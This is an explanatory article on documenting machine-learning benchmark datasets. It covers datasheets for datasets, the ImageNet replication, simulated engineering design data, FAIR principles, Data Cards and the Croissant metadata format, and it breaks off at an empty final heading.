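# Dataset documentation for machine-learning benchmarks: datasheets, dataset age and engineering design data

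## Why benchmark datasets need documentation

Dataset documentation is a written record of why and how people made a dataset, what it contains, and what others can sensibly use it for. It matters in every field that shares data, but machine learning depends on it in an unusual way. Researchers build programs that learn from examples, and they judge those programs on shared datasets that most of them had no part in making. More than 15,000 papers have used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Until 2018 the field had no standard form for recording where such a dataset came from. Several forms now exist, and engineers who train models on design data have started to write their own guidance.

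### Benchmarks, training data and test data

A benchmark is a dataset with a fixed task and scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, also count the public leaderboard as part of the benchmark. One of their examples is MNIST, a 1998 benchmark of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The task is to identify the digit, and the score is the share of pictures a model gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard MNIST as solved.

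A benchmark includes its scoring rule as well as its data. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025), a scheme for describing scientific benchmarks, gives the example of one dataset that supports two benchmarks. One measures hardware speed, provided that accuracy stays above a set minimum, and the other is used only to find the most accurate algorithm.

Benchmarks of this kind divide their data into training data and test data. A model learns from the training data, whose examples usually come with labels, which are the values the model must learn to predict. Researchers then run the model on the test data, which they kept out of training, because a model that had merely memorised its training examples would score perfectly on them. Many datasets also include validation data, which researchers use to adjust a model while they are building it.

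The score itself is an average. For a model *f* and *n* test examples, each with features *x* and a label *y*, the measured error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where ℓ measures how far the model's prediction lies from the label. What researchers want to know, though, is the error the model would make on fresh examples of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions under which the average is a good estimate of that error: the test data had no influence on the model, the test examples are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Anyone can count the examples. Whether they are independent draws, and from what population, depends on how somebody collected them, and the data files rarely hold a record of that.

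### The choices behind a score

ImageNet, the image benchmark central to the advances in computer vision in the 2010s, is the product of many choices about which pictures and labels to include. Its makers gathered pictures through web search engines and had at least ten paid online workers check each one. They removed duplicates and labels on which the workers disagreed. The competition version gave each picture one label out of 1,000, and its organisers added 90 breeds of dog to the list to make the task harder. Someone who downloads the pictures and labels can't see from them what the makers removed or why.

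Decisions about which pictures to keep affect a benchmark's scores. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) compared classes by how readily people matched the pictures to the label, and found that a standard model was generally more accurate on the classes that were easier for people. Keeping only pictures people agree on will therefore tend to make a benchmark easier than the real-world task it represents.

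Giving each picture a single label also causes problems. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about a fifth of ImageNet pictures have more than one plausible label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* uses a looser measure and reports that, for more than 70% of the pictures reviewed, annotators picked some other label at least half as often as the official one. The ImageNet competition allowed for this by marking an answer correct if the official label was among the model's five guesses. Under that rule, if a picture is labelled as a miniature schnauzer, a model that guesses the right breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan gets full marks, but a model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer and some objects found in a street gets none, even if the picture shows a dog in a street.

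In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet from new pictures, following the original procedure. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking held. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of pictures were assembled. Another possible explanation was that years of competition had fitted the models to the old test data, but that would not explain why newer and more accurate models showed a smaller drop.

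*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traced part of the drop to one such difference. The team that built the new set had tried to match old and new pictures by selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that a picture fits its label. That share is a noisy estimate when only a few workers see each picture, so some pictures qualify by luck. In a re-enactment of the procedure, the new set appeared to match the original at 0.71, but annotations held back from the selection put the true figure at 0.69. The new pictures were slightly harder, which nobody could have detected without the extra annotations. An adjustment based on five annotators per picture cut the accuracy gap from 11.7% to 8.5%, and one based on ten cut it to 7.3%. The number of workers per picture therefore accounted for a good part of what had looked like a failure of the models.

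Anyone who has to rely on a model needs to know its accuracy as well as its rank, and accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. Rankings have proved much more stable. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures built to resemble ImageNet only in size, on which the main models of the period finish in the same order as on ImageNet. If a benchmark is used only to pick the better of two methods, fairly sloppy data may do no harm.

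Benchmark rankings may also be less stable now, because large language models train on vast collections of web text and the people who evaluate them do not know how much of that text resembles the test. Even a stable ranking does not guarantee that a benchmark measures the right thing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found widespread gaps that weaken the claim that these benchmarks measure the intended abilities. Documentation alone cannot close those gaps, but it makes them easier for outsiders to find.

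### What an engineering design dataset looks like

Engineering design data often take the form of a table in which each row is a design and each column is either a feature of the design, such as a length or an angle, or a label. *DATED* (Picard, Schiffmann and Ahmed, 2023), a set of guidelines for creating synthetic engineering datasets, gives the example of the UIUC airfoil collection, which holds about 1,600 wing cross-sections. Each cross-section's row has 384 columns for the x and y coordinates of 192 points on the surface, and one more for the label, the ratio of lift to drag.

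Those airfoils are real designs. In a synthetic dataset, researchers typically choose a list of parameters and a range for each, which together define a design space, and have a computer sample designs from it. They then run each design through a solver, a program that computes its physical behaviour from equations. For designs that involve air or water, the solver often uses computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the simulation of fluid flow. A detailed CFD run can take hours for a single shape, which is too long for an engineer who wants to compare thousands. The engineer can instead run the solver on one set of designs, use the results to train a surrogate model, which is a fast approximation of the solver, and screen new designs with that.

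Labels from a solver depend on human judgment, as labels from paid online workers do, because somebody chose the solver and its settings. Picard and colleagues explain that when a full simulation of every design is impractical, researchers may stop an accurate solver early or use a simpler model instead. The resulting column of numbers looks the same either way. In their table of compressor designs, designs that do not work have placeholder values, an efficiency of 0 and a pressure ratio of 1, because the simulation yields no meaningful value. A user who did not know this could train a surrogate model on these values as if they were results.

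Most of a dataset's value also comes from its labels. ShapeNet, a large public library of three-dimensional shapes, contains 4,043 aircraft models, but none has a performance label, so an engineer must run simulations before using them.

Public data is scarce in engineering design. Picard and colleagues mention real-world collections of about 1,000 sketches and 4,500 bicycle designs, and say that companies guard the larger ones. In *A Framework and Prototype for a Navigable Map of Datasets*, Bank and Herber (2026) note that computer vision and language processing have established benchmarks, while engineering design researchers often work with small, proprietary or improvised datasets. They see synthetic data as a way to fill the gaps, provided its makers label it clearly and document how they generated it.

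The name DATED in the title of the 2023 guidelines can be confused with the ordinary word "dated", meaning old. The guidelines cover sampling, simulating and testing designs, and have no special connection with the age of data. The paper does not explain what the letters in DATED stand for.

### Metadata, provenance and the FAIR principles

Metadata are structured information about a dataset, such as its author, date, format and licence. Provenance is the record of where the data came from and what was done to them before they reached the user. For the airfoil table, the metadata would include the file format and release date. The provenance would include the source of each set of coordinates and the method and settings used to obtain each lift-to-drag ratio.

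Science in general had guidance on both before machine learning did. At a workshop in Leiden in 2014, researchers, publishers and others drafted what became the FAIR principles, and Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, gave them their first formal publication. Under these principles data should be:

- Findable: the data and metadata have a permanent, unique identifier and appear in a searchable index.
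- Accessible: people and programs can retrieve them through an open, standard protocol, with a login where necessary.
- Interoperable: they use shared formats and vocabularies, so that others can combine them with other data.
- Reusable: they come with a clear licence, detailed provenance and a description that meets the standards of the field.

FAIR data need not be open data. A hospital could keep patient records closed and still meet many of the FAIR principles by publishing good metadata and the rules for gaining access. GO FAIR's short online guide, *FAIR Principles*, states that the metadata should outlast the data. Much of this is meant to help software. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted a program to be able to determine what an unfamiliar file is, whether it is relevant and whether the licence permits its use.

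The FAIR principles were not intended as a standard or a specification. "Rich" metadata and "detailed" provenance are goals, and each field has to decide what they mean in practice. Some fields have done so. Biologists have curated repositories such as GenBank and the Protein Data Bank, and laboratories that work with X-rays and neutrons have a common file format, NeXus, which *Considerations for FAIR data catalogs from DAPHNE4NFDI* gives as an example of interoperability. Machine learning had no such agreement on what the maker of a dataset should write down. A dataset could satisfy a loose reading of FAIR even if its documentation omitted how many workers checked each picture.

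### The comparison with electronic components

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) reported in *Datasheets for Datasets* that many datasets came with little or no documentation of the setting in which they were collected, how well they represented any population, or what uses their makers recommended. When the group tried to document two well-known datasets after the fact, one of face photographs and one of film reviews, they had to mark some answers as unknown.

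"Datasheets for Datasets" is mainly concerned that people will use a dataset, or a model trained on it, in a setting it does not suit. The paper cites commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. These were close to perfect for light-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women ran as high as 33%. A customer who knew only the average accuracy would not have known about this difference.

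As a remedy, Gebru and colleagues proposed that each dataset have a datasheet like those used in electronics. Every electronic component, from a resistor to a processor, has a data sheet that sets out its function, operating limits, dimensions and behaviour under test. The examples they cite run from 2 pages for a resistor to 56 for a microcontroller, and the one for a small capacitor includes a graph of how its capacitance changes over 1,000 hours. Engineers need this detail because a part's nominal value is not enough to decide whether it will work in a given circuit. In the datasheet for a dataset, its makers would answer set questions about its purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance.

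The comparison with electronic components helps more in deciding what dataset documentation should contain than in explaining why anyone would write it, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledged. A manufacturer that fails to state a component's limits may be liable when the component fails, and no builder would buy one without a data sheet. In machine learning, it is hard to trace a failure back to a dataset, and people were already training models on data whose limitations they did not understand. The electronics industry also started organising earlier. Its standards body, the International Electrotechnical Commission, dates from 1906 and had some 9,000 standards in use by 2018.

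In one respect, datasets need documentation more than electronic components do. A buyer who doubts a resistor's datasheet can measure the resistor, but nobody can work out from a folder of pictures which ones the makers rejected, or from a column of drag figures how early someone stopped the solver. If the makers don't record this information, it is usually lost.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied in several ways whether datasheets and their successors have made a difference. Templates, guidelines and conference rules set out what authors are supposed to record. To find out what authors actually record, auditors go through published datasets and count how many of the expected items are present. Auditors can see that a field is blank, but they have a much harder time telling whether a completed one is accurate.

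Interviews are the best source on why people write or skip documentation, although the people who agree to talk may not be typical. Citation studies are much broader in scope. They track which datasets researchers reuse and how old those datasets are, so they can reveal habits that no individual would report. They are weak on causes, because a well-documented dataset may also come from a well-known laboratory, and either could explain its popularity.

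An experiment that gives documentation to only some users avoids that problem, but the task is short and somewhat artificial. Case reports describe how the makers of a particular dataset documented it. They can show that thorough documentation is feasible in engineering, but not that it is common.

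## What a datasheet asks authors to record

Gebru and colleagues arranged their final list of 50 questions into seven groups that follow a dataset's life, from the reasons for making it to its maintenance. Each group ends with room for other comments, and dataset creators can skip questions that do not apply. They should read the questions on composition, collection and preprocessing before starting that work, while they can still change their plans, and answer them afterwards. They should answer the questions on distribution and maintenance before releasing the data.

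The questions are mainly meant to make the people who build a dataset think about what they are doing, and to give the people who use it enough information to choose sensibly. Gebru and colleagues also had other readers in mind, including journalists, policy makers and people whose data are in the dataset. Someone without access to a dataset might use its datasheet to build a similar one.

### How the questions developed

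The first draft went online on 23 March 2018, and the team revised its questions over roughly two years. The final version appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in December 2021. The questions below are from that version unless dated otherwise.

The team based its first questions on its own experience with misused and biased datasets. It tested them by writing datasheets for two existing datasets: Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of news photographs for face recognition research, and a set of film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had sorted into positive and negative. The test revealed gaps and repetition, so the team revised the questions and took them to product teams at two large American technology companies. It helped some of these teams write answers and noted which questions didn't produce useful ones. Dozens of researchers, practitioners and policy makers commented on the public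 draft, and lawyers reviewed the questions.

The 2018 draft had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations. Product teams tended to avoid those questions when they were grouped together, and were more likely to answer them when they came up at the relevant stage of the work. Gebru and colleagues therefore moved the section's topics into the other sections; consent, for example, is now covered under collection. They observed the teams' behavior in practice but don't report how many teams took part or how much the answers improved.

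The lawyers' comments led to another change. The 2018 draft included a question about whether a dataset complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Few dataset makers are qualified to make that legal judgment. The final version has factual questions instead, such as whether people knew about the collection, consented to it and could later withdraw their consent.

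The team also reworded questions to discourage yes/no answers, with partial success. In the 2018 datasheet for the film reviews, the entire answer to whether the preprocessing software was available is "No." The final version of that question also asks for a link if the answer is yes, so a bare "no" is still a complete answer. A few questions require an explanation of a "no". For example, dataset makers who say their sample is not representative have to explain why.

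| Subject | First draft, March 2018 | Final version, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Law and ethics | A separate section, with a direct question about the GDPR | Factual questions in several sections |
| Uses | Scattered over other sections | A separate section, which includes tasks to avoid |
| Scoring | Recommended splits, evaluation measures and first results | Recommended splits only |
| Obsolescence | How makers will announce that the dataset is obsolete | How makers will announce that an older version is obsolete |
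| What the form covers | Datasets, programming interfaces and pretrained models | Datasets |
| Automation | A planned survey that would automatically produce a datasheet | Not intended to be automated |
| Worked examples | Face photographs and film reviews | Film reviews |

The change to the scoring questions matters most for benchmarks. Makers can answer every question in the final version, describing the data and any recommended split into training and test sets, without stating how to calculate the score.

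### The seven groups of questions

The motivation questions cover why the dataset was made, who made it and on whose behalf, and who paid for it. The answers help readers avoid using the data for a purpose it was not built for, or overlooking a funder's interest in the result. The film reviews, for instance, were collected for research on telling positive from negative opinions. Anyone who wants to detect opinions in private emails should know this, because people write reviews to give an opinion but write emails for many reasons.

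Composition is the longest group, with 15 questions. Makers state what each example represents, how many there are, what the labels mean, and whether anything is missing, wrong or duplicated. The most important question is probably whether the dataset is complete or a sample from a larger set. If it is a sample, makers name the larger set and explain how they checked that the sample represents it. Without this information, users can easily assume that a sample chosen for convenience is representative. The film reviews all come from one internet newsgroup, and Pang and Lee kept at most 40 by any one author so that a few prolific reviewers would not dominate.

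This group also covers recommended splits and the reasons for them. Labeled Faces in the Wild has a split that puts all of a person's photographs in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a model could do well on the test by memorizing faces from the training set.

In the collection section, dataset creators state whether they observed each value directly, took it from a report or inferred it from other data, and how they validated the reported and inferred values. In a column of numbers, an age that a program guessed from a photograph looks the same as one taken from a birth certificate. Creators also describe their equipment or software, their sampling strategy, who collected the data and how much they were paid. If the data concern people, creators must state whether those people were notified and gave consent.

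Dataset makers could answer all the collection questions and still leave out something important. None of the 50 questions covers how many workers judged each example, a number that mattered when researchers rebuilt ImageNet. A careful maker would include it under procedures, but another could write only "paid online workers, with a majority vote."

The preprocessing questions cover what makers did to the data after collecting them, whether they kept the raw data and whether others can get the software they used. Processing can remove information that a later user needs. Gebru and colleagues give the example of text reduced to a "bag of words", a list of the words in a document without their order. This may be good enough for sorting documents by topic, but it is useless for any task that depends on word order. Pang and Lee dropped the film reviews with middling star ratings. On a five-star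 scale, they counted four or more stars as positive and two or fewer as negative. A model trained on the remaining reviews has no lukewarm examples to learn from, so it may well be less accurate on ordinary reviews.

In the section on uses, makers record how people have already used the dataset, how else they could use it, and how they should not use it. Makers also describe anything about the data that could lead to unfair treatment or other harm, and what users could do about it. These questions are meant to prevent mistakes such as using a face dataset with few dark-skinned women to build a product for everyone. The answers depend heavily on the maker's imagination, and Gebru and colleagues accept that nobody can foresee every use.

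The distribution section covers how and when the dataset is released, its licence, other parties' rights and any export controls. Being able to download a dataset does not give someone the right to use it freely, though people often assume it does. For example, the newspapers kept the copyright in the photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, and the dataset has no licence, only a request to cite a paper.

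The maintenance questions cover who looks after the dataset, how to reach them, where they list errors, and whether they will issue updates or accept contributions. Without this information, people may keep using data with known faults or compare results from different versions. The film-review dataset grew from 1,400 reviews in its early versions to 2,000 in version 2.0. Repairs to the early data also changed the published results slightly. One simple classifier's accuracy rose from 81.0% to 81.5%, and researchers often claim improvements of that size.

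### Questions about time

Several sections of a datasheet include questions about time. In the collection section, dataset creators state when they collected the data and whether that matches when the data was created. Gebru and colleagues give the example of a recent crawl of old news articles. If a dataset was collected in 2020 from 1990s articles, a user who saw only the release date might assume that its language and facts were current.

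In the composition section, makers who rely on outside material, such as web pages or other datasets, state whether anyone guarantees that it will continue to exist and stay the same, and whether an official archive holds the complete dataset, including the outside material as it was when the dataset was created. This matters most for datasets distributed as lists of links. If a tenth of the links stop working, researchers who download the dataset a few years apart will train on different data.

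Most of the remaining questions about time are in the maintenance section. Makers describe how often they will update the dataset and how they will tell users about updates. If the dataset includes data about people, they state any limit on how long they may keep that data. They also state whether they will keep supporting older versions and, if not, how they will tell users that those versions are obsolete.

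The last question is narrower than in the first draft, which asked how users would learn that the dataset itself had become obsolete. A dataset with only one version can still become obsolete, because the world has changed or because models have reached the maximum score. No question in the final list clearly covers this, and none asks for a date after which the makers would advise against using the data.

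Information about when data was collected is also easy to lose. Both of the 2018 example datasheets give the collection period as "Unknown". Gebru and colleagues chose these two datasets largely because their makers had documented them exceptionally well, so this information is unlikely to be easier to find for an average dataset of the same age.

### An example: Labeled Faces in the Wild

The 2018 datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild shows the kind of information the form collects. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released the dataset in 2007, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. They wanted to study face recognition in ordinary photographs, where nobody controls the lighting or the pose. The task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person.

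The dataset holds 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, of whom 1,680 appear more than once. It is derived from an earlier dataset, Faces in the Wild, which Tamara Berg had gathered from online news articles. The makers ran a standard face detector on Berg's pictures and removed false detections and duplicates. They took each person's name from the caption, so a caption error could become a label error. They then cropped each face and scaled it to 250 by 250 pixels.

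The answer on preprocessing gives the version number of the face-detection software and the settings the makers used, which is enough detail for someone to repeat much of the work. No single script runs all the steps, but all the software is open source.

The datasheet also contains the scoring rule, which the 2018 questions still covered. The makers divided the final test data into ten parts. A researcher trains on nine of them, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the percentage of correct answers on part *i*, the researcher reports at least the mean and its standard error:

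$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i, \qquad S_E = \frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{10}}$$

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the ten percentages. Researchers must also state whether they used people's names in training. With the names, they can make additional training pairs, so a score obtained that way is not directly comparable with one obtained without them.

The most candid answer was to the question of whether the collection procedure had achieved its purpose. The face detector may make more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. It also missed most faces seen from the side, so the dataset has few of them. About 77.5% of the people are male and 83.5% are White. Only 1.57% are 20 or younger, so the dataset is probably a poor choice for a company that wants to recognise schoolchildren.

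The dataset's makers could not have reported these percentages in 2007 without extra work, because nobody had labelled the photographs by age, sex or race. Researchers at Michigan State University estimated the percentages in 2014, and Gebru and colleagues copied them into the datasheet.

Several answers are "Unknown". The datasheet does not record who collected the data, how much they were paid, or when the data was collected. The team also could not find out whether any information was missing from the dataset or whether outsiders had a way to contribute. The final version's example, which covers the film reviews, describes such answers as unknown to the datasheet's authors. This wording is more accurate because the people who made a dataset may remember things they never wrote down.

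In its brief legal and ethical answers, the datasheet says that the people in the photographs did not know they were being put into a dataset and did not consent. It rates the risk of harm as minimal because the pictures were already public. This argument is weak, since thousands of cropped and named faces in one file can serve purposes that scattered news pages cannot. The datasheet also says that the dataset does not comply with the GDPR, because nobody asked the subjects for consent. The researchers who gave this answer had not made the dataset, and a lawyer would need to judge whether they were right.

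### Limits and costs

Gebru and colleagues insist that writing a datasheet should not be automated. Software could count the examples or list the file formats, but the main purpose for makers is to reflect on their choices and perhaps change them. The later versions state this explicitly, though the survey planned in 2018 does not necessarily conflict with it if people would still have had to write the answers.

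A datasheet also doesn't replace a system that tracks provenance or versions. Such a system can record each operation on the data as it happens, whereas a datasheet is a summary that people write at one point in time. For a dataset that changes occasionally, Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet with each version. They concede that datasheets may not suit data that change constantly. In an earlier version of their paper, they suggested that makers of streaming data might report the number of examples per second instead of a total.

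A dataset's makers describe their own work in a datasheet, and the procedure includes no independent check, so a datasheet doesn't prove what the dataset contains. Honest mistakes also get through. The 2018 datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild gives the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in a table. The first figure must be right, because it equals the 1,680 people with several photographs plus the 4,069 with only one. Readers can catch this error by adding the numbers, but they would need the data to find most errors in a datasheet.

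Gebru and colleagues make only modest claims about bias. To check a dataset for bias, makers often need to know the age, sex or race of the people in it, but privacy rules may prevent them from collecting this information. Gebru and colleagues suggest that makers of datasets about people work with specialists in fields such as anthropology and sociology.

"Datasheets for Datasets" stresses the time needed to write a datasheet more than any other drawback. A datasheet may save dataset makers from answering the same questions by email, but writing one will always take work, and organisations will have to change their routines and incentives to allow for it. The first draft also mentioned delays, bad publicity and the burden on small organisations. A later draft warned that a datasheet could expose a company to legal risk, for instance by revealing proprietary information. The final version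 omits that warning, although the risk remains for companies whose data are a trade secret.

The team expected dataset makers to adapt the questions, and it recommended an incomplete datasheet over none. Others have found the list too long. Fox, Gajderowicz and Lyu (2024), in *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data*, call completing it "a daunting task" that requires more information than the person cataloguing a dataset may have or be willing to give. They count 56 questions, apparently because they include most of the spaces for other comments. They also object that the answers are ordinary prose, which people have to read and search engines handle poorly. Such objections have led to several shorter and more structured formats.

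A short list of boxes to tick would be quicker to fill in and easier to search, but it would cover only what its designers had thought to include. Much of the useful detail about Labeled Faces in the Wild, such as the shortage of side views, comes from paragraph-length answers to open questions.

### Which questions suit simulated designs

Nine of the 50 questions apply only to data about people. Three composition questions cover subgroups, the possibility of identifying individuals, and sensitive information. Five collection questions cover how the makers reached people, notice, consent, withdrawal of consent, and the likely effect on those people. One maintenance question covers how long the makers may keep the data. Gebru and colleagues recommend reading "data about people" broadly, to include any text people wrote. On that reading, hand-drawn design sketches would probably qualify, but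 computer-generated wing shapes would not.

That leaves 41 questions for a dataset of simulated designs. A few will rarely matter, such as the one about offensive content. Others may matter more than they do for photographs. Export controls can apply to aerospace designs, for example, and an industrial partner may regard its shapes as confidential. Most of the technical questions carry over well once they are put in engineering terms:

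| Datasheet question | What the maker of a simulated dataset could record |
|---|---|
| What larger set is this a sample of? | The design space, with every parameter and its range |
| What was the sampling strategy? | The method that picked designs from that space |
| What is the label? | The computed quantity, such as drag, with its units and operating conditions |
| Is any information missing? | Designs for which the solver failed, and any placeholder values |
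| How did you validate derived values? | Comparisons with measurements or a more accurate solver |
| Are there recommended splits? | Whether near-identical variants of a design can fall on both sides |
| Did you save the raw data? | Whether users get the full simulated flow or only the final drag figure |

Answering the question about missing information would have revealed the problem with the placeholder values in the compressor designs. The question about sampling is equally valuable, because a surrogate model is usually reliable only for designs similar to those it was trained on, and a user can't tell which designs those are without knowing the sampled ranges.

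However, there are no specific questions about the simulation itself. An engineer who wanted to judge or repeat the results would also need to know:

- the solver's name and version, and the equations or simplified physical models it used;
- the mesh, which is the grid of small cells into which the solver divides the space around a design;
- the convergence criterion, which determines when the solver stops repeating its calculation because the result has almost ceased to change;
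- the boundary conditions, such as the speed of the incoming air.

The mesh and the point at which the solver stops affect the labels. On a coarse mesh, a solver can miss small features of the flow and compute a different drag for the same car. If it stops too early, the error may vary from one design to the next, and a surrogate model will learn those errors along with the physics. Two datasets of the same cars could therefore have different labels even if their makers gave nearly identical answers in their datasheets.

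The closest question in the final list is about the "mechanisms or procedures" used for collection and how they were validated. Its examples include software programs, so a conscientious engineer could record the solver, mesh and convergence criterion there. But "CFD simulation, validated against published results" would also answer the question, without giving enough detail for anyone to rerun a case. The question about available software covers only programs used for preprocessing, cleaning and labelling. Few engineers are likely to count a solver as a labelling program, though one could argue that it is one because it produces the labels.

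Gebru and colleagues expected such gaps. In an earlier version of their paper, they noted that the most important facts about a dataset may be specific to its field. For language data, for example, it can help to know the labellers' native language. They suggested building on the metadata practices already used in fields such as geoscience and medicine. Someone experienced in running solvers would have to write the extra questions for simulated designs.

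## Shorter, machine-readable and scored alternatives

Datasheets take a long time to write, their prose answers are hard for software to process, and they include no measure of data quality. Researchers have designed other kinds of documentation to address one or another of these problems. Most cover less than a datasheet or suit fewer kinds of data, although one proposal calls for five documents instead of one.

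### Data statements and nutrition labels

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for datasets of human language. A data statement covers the role and background of the annotators as well as the contents of the dataset (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025, *Datasheets Aren't Enough*). *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) gives an example of why background matters. A model trained on data from Australian speakers could be less accurate for users in the United States, and someone who knew only that the data were in English would not expect this. Most of a data statement would be blank for a table of wing shapes, which has no speakers and usually no annotators.

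Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed the Dataset Nutrition Label in 2018, modelled on the nutrition panel on packaged food. Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, describe it as a summary diagnosis of a dataset's quality. Its modules follow a standard layout, and some are filled in from checklists and others from statistical analysis of the data. This format suits someone who wants to compare several datasets quickly, but a summary leaves little room for explanation. For example, a statistical module could count the zeros in the table of compressor designs, but somebody would still have to explain that they are placeholders.

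### Google's Data Cards

A Data Card is a structured summary for people who make decisions about a dataset, including some who will never open it. It is different from the dataset card on a Hugging Face page. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson developed the format at Google over two years and worked with 12 teams to produce 22 cards (*Data Cards*, 2022). The cards' intended readers range from engineers to policy staff and ethics reviewers. *Data Cards* recommends a different kind of document for members of the public who use the finished products.

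The template covers 31 themes, such as funding, sources, labelling and known patterns in the data. Each theme has questions at up to three levels of detail. For sensitive personal attributes, the overview question is whether the dataset contains any. A more detailed question is whether the makers collected each attribute on purpose or whether someone could infer it from other data. The most detailed question is why they included it and how that might affect the dataset's use. Pushkarna and colleagues found the overview questions easiest to answer but least useful. The detailed ones were hardest, because makers had to put into words things they knew but had never written down.

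One of the cards describes a dataset of 30,000 pictures with 100,000 boxes drawn around people, each labelled with the person's apparent gender and age range. Nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown", and Google's internal reviewers couldn't tell whether that was acceptable. The share was fairly typical for such data, and the team attributed it to the size of the boxes, 30% of which covered less than 1% of the picture. The makers then added a section on box sizes. The case shows how a card can prompt a useful question, though the people reporting it had designed the format and had no comparison team working without cards.

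The format's flexibility also causes problems. Teams often copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template, which saved time but spread errors. They deleted questions that seemed irrelevant, reworded others, and wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. Pushkarna and colleagues responded by having reviewers grade each card from "poor" to "outstanding" on five aspects of its usefulness to readers. A card can earn a good grade even if the dataset it describes is bad.

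### Separate documents for each stage

Data Cards and datasheets can both be written after the dataset is finished, when it is too late to change much. To address this, *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) borrows from software engineering and proposes a separate document, with a named owner, for each stage of a dataset's life.

| Document | Main questions | People involved |
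|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Who needs the data, for what, and with what properties? | Owner, stakeholders, reviewers |
| Design document | Would an existing dataset do? If not, how will the team meet the requirements? | Owner, subject experts, reviewers |
| Implementation diary | What did the team do, why, and what went wrong? | Owner, data creators, labellers |
| Testing report | Does the dataset meet the requirements, and is it safe to use? | Data scientists, adversarial testers |
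| Maintenance plan | How will someone find and fix errors and out-of-date data? | Maintainer, funder, people who report or contest errors |

Separating requirements from design is meant to stop teams from choosing a method before they know what they need. In software, a requirement might be that a function returns a sorted list, while the sorting method is a design choice. The testing report can then compare the finished dataset with the written requirements. It also covers adversarial testing, in which someone looks for ways the data could cause harm, such as by revealing private information.

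The maintenance plan fills a gap in the datasheet, which has no clear question about when a whole dataset becomes obsolete. Hutchinson and colleagues want teams to check regularly whether the data still match the part of the world they are supposed to represent. They note that it is easier to find money to create a dataset than to maintain it. In their view, a team that can neither pay for the upkeep nor accept the risks of neglect should not create the dataset.

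All this makes the documentation long. Five documents with owners and reviewers may be reasonable for a large company, but a doctoral student with a few thousand simulations would probably have to fill every role. And no one can reliably reconstruct a diary for a dataset that is ten years old.

### How Croissant describes a dataset

Croissant is a metadata format for programs to read. MLCommons, an association with members from industry and universities, maintains it. A Croissant record is a text file of named values that describes a dataset's files and how to load them. A repository can add a record to an existing dataset without changing the dataset's files. The format extends schema.org, a vocabulary that website owners use to describe their pages to search engines.

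*Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) divides its format into four layers and illustrates it with PASS, a large collection of pictures that contain no people.

| Layer | What it describes | Example from PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset metadata | The dataset as a whole | Name, description, citation, web address and licence |
| Resources | The files | A table in CSV format, an archive, and the JPEG pictures inside the archive |
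| Structure | How the files' contents form records | One record per picture, with the picture, an identifying code and coordinates |
| Semantics | What the values mean | The two coordinates are the latitude and longitude of a place |

The record contains enough detail for a program to assemble the data. The program downloads the archive and selects the files whose names end in ".jpg". It removes that ending to get each picture's code, finds the row with the same code in the CSV table, and attaches the latitude and longitude from that row to the picture. Without the record, each user would have to work out how the two files are connected and write a program to join them.

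Croissant can also store a checksum for each file, a short code computed from the file's contents. If the checksum of a downloaded file differs from the one in the record, the file has changed or the download has failed. For benchmarks, a record can mark the training, validation and test data and identify the labels. A user can then download only the validation pictures from COCO 2014, a computer vision dataset. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) still classes these machine-learning features as experimental.

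Every record must include the dataset's name, description, licence, web address, creator, publication date and files. The creation date and the date of the last change are only recommended, so a valid record need not show how old the data are. The PASS example in the specification lacks two of the required fields, the creator and the publication date.

Croissant's core fields describe how to load a dataset more fully than the decisions people made about it. Croissant-RAI, the responsible-AI extension, adds fields for the data's life cycle, labelling, safety, fairness and regulatory compliance. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) presents the extension, which draws on datasheets and Data Cards. The extension's designers compared existing vocabularies for overlaps and gaps, then tried the resulting fields on sample datasets. A program can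 find a record's labelling field, but a person still has to judge an answer written in prose.

Akhtar and colleagues tested Croissant by having nine volunteers describe ten well-known datasets, with three people working on each. The volunteers rated the metadata as readable, understandable, complete and concise. All nine came from the community developing Croissant, so the test is weak evidence of how well newcomers would cope.

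### Croissant in 2026

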